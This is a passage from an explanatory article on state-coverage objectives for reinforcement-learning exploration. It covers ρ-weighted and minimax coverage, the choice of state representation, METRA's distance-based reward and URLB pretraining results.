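The first agent has an almost perfect entropy score, although it needs a million steps on average for each visit to the neglected state. The second agent visits every state at least once in 198 steps on average, and it scores far better than the first on the measures with ρ = 2 and above.

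If the agent could divide its time freely, the choice of ρ wouldn't matter, because every member of the family has its best value when d is proportional to μ. The choice matters when the environment rules this out. Suppose an agent can move freely between A, B and C but can only reach D by jumping from A. A jump succeeds one time in ten, and the agent leaves D after one step. Each visit to D therefore costs ten steps in A on average. With equal weights on the four states, the objectives lead to these distributions:

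| Objective | A | B | C | D | Bound on episodes to reach a random goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 36.7% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 3.7% | 9.2 |
| ρ = 1 | 45.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 8.1 |
| ρ = 2 | 57.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 5.8% | 7.5 |
| Minimax | 76.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10.1 |

The last column uses Lee and colleagues' bound for equally likely goals. This bound is the ρ = 2 objective with weights equal to the square roots of the goal probabilities, so ρ = 2 gives the lowest value. SMM with a uniform target maximises entropy instead. When the agent can't reach that target, SMM's objective is therefore not the best one by the measure that Lee and colleagues use to justify the target.

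Minimax coverage fails badly when a state is almost unreachable. If only one jump in 1,000 succeeded, the minimax agent would spend 99.7% of its time in A and 0.1% in each of the other states. It would neglect B and C, which are easy to visit, to gain a few more visits to D. Jin and colleagues avoid this by ignoring states rarer than a set threshold.

Uniform coverage is also not ideal for learning an environment's transition probabilities, because an agent needs more observations of unpredictable actions than of predictable ones. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* shows that the ρ = 2 objective minimises the average estimation error if each weight is the square root of the variance of the action's outcome. An action with a 50:50 outcome then gets about five times the weight of one with a 99:1 outcome.

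The paper's algorithm repeatedly computes the policy with the highest return under the reward (μ/d)^ρ, using the visits so far to estimate d. Its error shrinks as t^(−1/3) with the number of steps t, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps. The constants in this result grow rapidly with ρ. The analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are known, and the paper contains no experiments, so whether a higher ρ would help a learning agent remains an open question.

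### Uniform over what?

Even when uniform coverage is possible, what counts as uniform depends on how the designer describes the states. Suppose a robot's speed ranges from 0 to 1 metre per second. If the robot covers speed uniformly, it spends half its time below 0.5 metres per second. If it covers kinetic energy uniformly, it spends only a quarter of its time there, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. These targets differ even though speed and kinetic energy give the same information about how fast the robot is moving.

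With images, the difference can be much larger. Suppose one room always looks the same, and another has a screen that shows 99 different pictures. Uniform coverage of images means spending 99% of the time in the room with the screen, while uniform coverage of positions means dividing the time equally between the rooms. A learned representation might discard the pictures and weight the rooms equally. It might also not distinguish the rooms at all, in which case the agent could stay in one of them forever without reducing its measured coverage.

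The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter before the agent can cover anything evenly. ROVER's maze experiment counted only positions. That is sensible for navigation, but an agent that later has to control its speed would need a different target.

### Covering distances instead of states

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) argues that an agent can't fully cover a large state space if the state description keeps every detail. Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, has 29 state dimensions in the paper's version, and splitting each one in half gives 537 million cells. An agent that seeks unfamiliar states may then keep changing its leg pose and never walk far, as in the RAMP study. Park and colleagues report that methods designed to cover all states or learn all the dynamics failed to cover Ant's state space.

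Their method, METRA, covers a small learned space instead. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and the distances between these lists have to respect the number of steps between states. Before each episode, the program draws a random direction z in the learned space. The agent then receives the reward

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\quad\text{with}\quad\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le1\text{ for states one step apart}$$

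The reward is positive when the agent moves in direction z and negative when it moves back. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance moved in that direction, so the agent earns nothing by moving back and forth. Training adjusts the network φ to maximize the same total under the constraint.

The constraint determines which differences the learned space represents, because states that are n steps apart can be at most n units apart in that space. Suppose Ant can walk 200 steps from the start in any direction but can change from any leg pose to any other in ten steps. Two positions on opposite sides of the floor can then be 400 units apart, while two leg poses at the same position can be at most ten units apart. If φ has only two dimensions, it can achieve the largest distances by representing position on the floor. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis,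 which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

Because METRA measures distance in steps rather than pixel differences, it can also learn from images. Park and colleagues report that it was the first method to discover diverse ways for a simulated quadruped and humanoid to move, using images and no task reward.

METRA does not aim for even coverage, however. The agent earns the most reward by going as far as possible in each direction, so it may only pass through the places along the way. The method also treats distant states as more important. A switch five steps from the start is at most five units away in the learned space, so the agent has little incentive to reach it unless it gives access to distant states, even if it is the only thing a later task needs. METRA also handles one-way moves poorly. If the agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to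 climb back, the constraint still keeps the two places within one unit of each other.

### Does coverage help with later tasks?

The value of any target depends on what the agent does afterwards. In 2021, *URLB* tested how well eight methods, all using the same learning algorithm, prepared agents for later tasks. Agents explored without a task reward for up to two million steps, then trained with one for 100,000 more. The three simulated robots (Walker, the four-legged Quadruped and the Jaco arm) had four tasks each, with a maximum score of 1,000 per task.

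The table shows average scores for RND, SMM and an agent without pretraining, from ten runs per task. The Jaco result for images covers only two tasks, reaching towards the bottom left and reaching towards the bottom right.

| Robot and input | Exploration steps | No pretraining | RND | SMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, state variables | 100,000 | 628 | 706 | 491 |
| Quadruped, state variables | 100,000 | 254 | 315 | 317 |
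| Jaco, state variables | 100,000 | 100 | 148 | 53 |
| Walker, images | 2 million | 119 | 281 | 55 |
| Quadruped, images | 2 million | 224 | 381 | 190 |
| Jaco, images | 2 million | 23 | 43 | 1 |

RND scored higher than no pretraining in all six rows, while SMM scored lower in five. SMM's one gain, on Quadruped with state variables, could be due to chance.

The benchmark tested the skill-based version of SMM, and the other two skill-based methods also did poorly. The paper suggests that their skill spaces were too small. Episodes continue after a robot falls over, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. Problems with skills can't fully explain the results with images, because APT doesn't use skills and still averaged only 61 on Walker. SMM and APT may both have lacked a good representation of the images. The benchmark also fine-tuned only each method's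 last policy, not SMM's mixture of policies.

More exploration didn't reliably help either. With state variables, extending RND's exploration from 100,000 to two million steps raised its average on Quadruped from 315 to 671 but lowered it on Jaco from 148 to 113. When the paper grouped the methods by type, longer exploration left results the same or worse in 9 of 18 comparisons. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent trained on the task for two million steps.

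The benchmark measured task scores and not which states the agents had visited, so these results don't isolate the effect of coverage. An agent that has covered many states may still start a task from a policy that is hard to adapt, and an agent that has only learned to stay upright and move could do well at running without covering much else.

The low scores with images soon improved. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal performance on the same tasks with a method that learns a model of the environment. The paper notes that the environment hardly changes between exploration and the later task, which helps such a model stay accurate. Pretraining still helped in a separate test where the environment's appearance changed or the researchers disturbed the robot.
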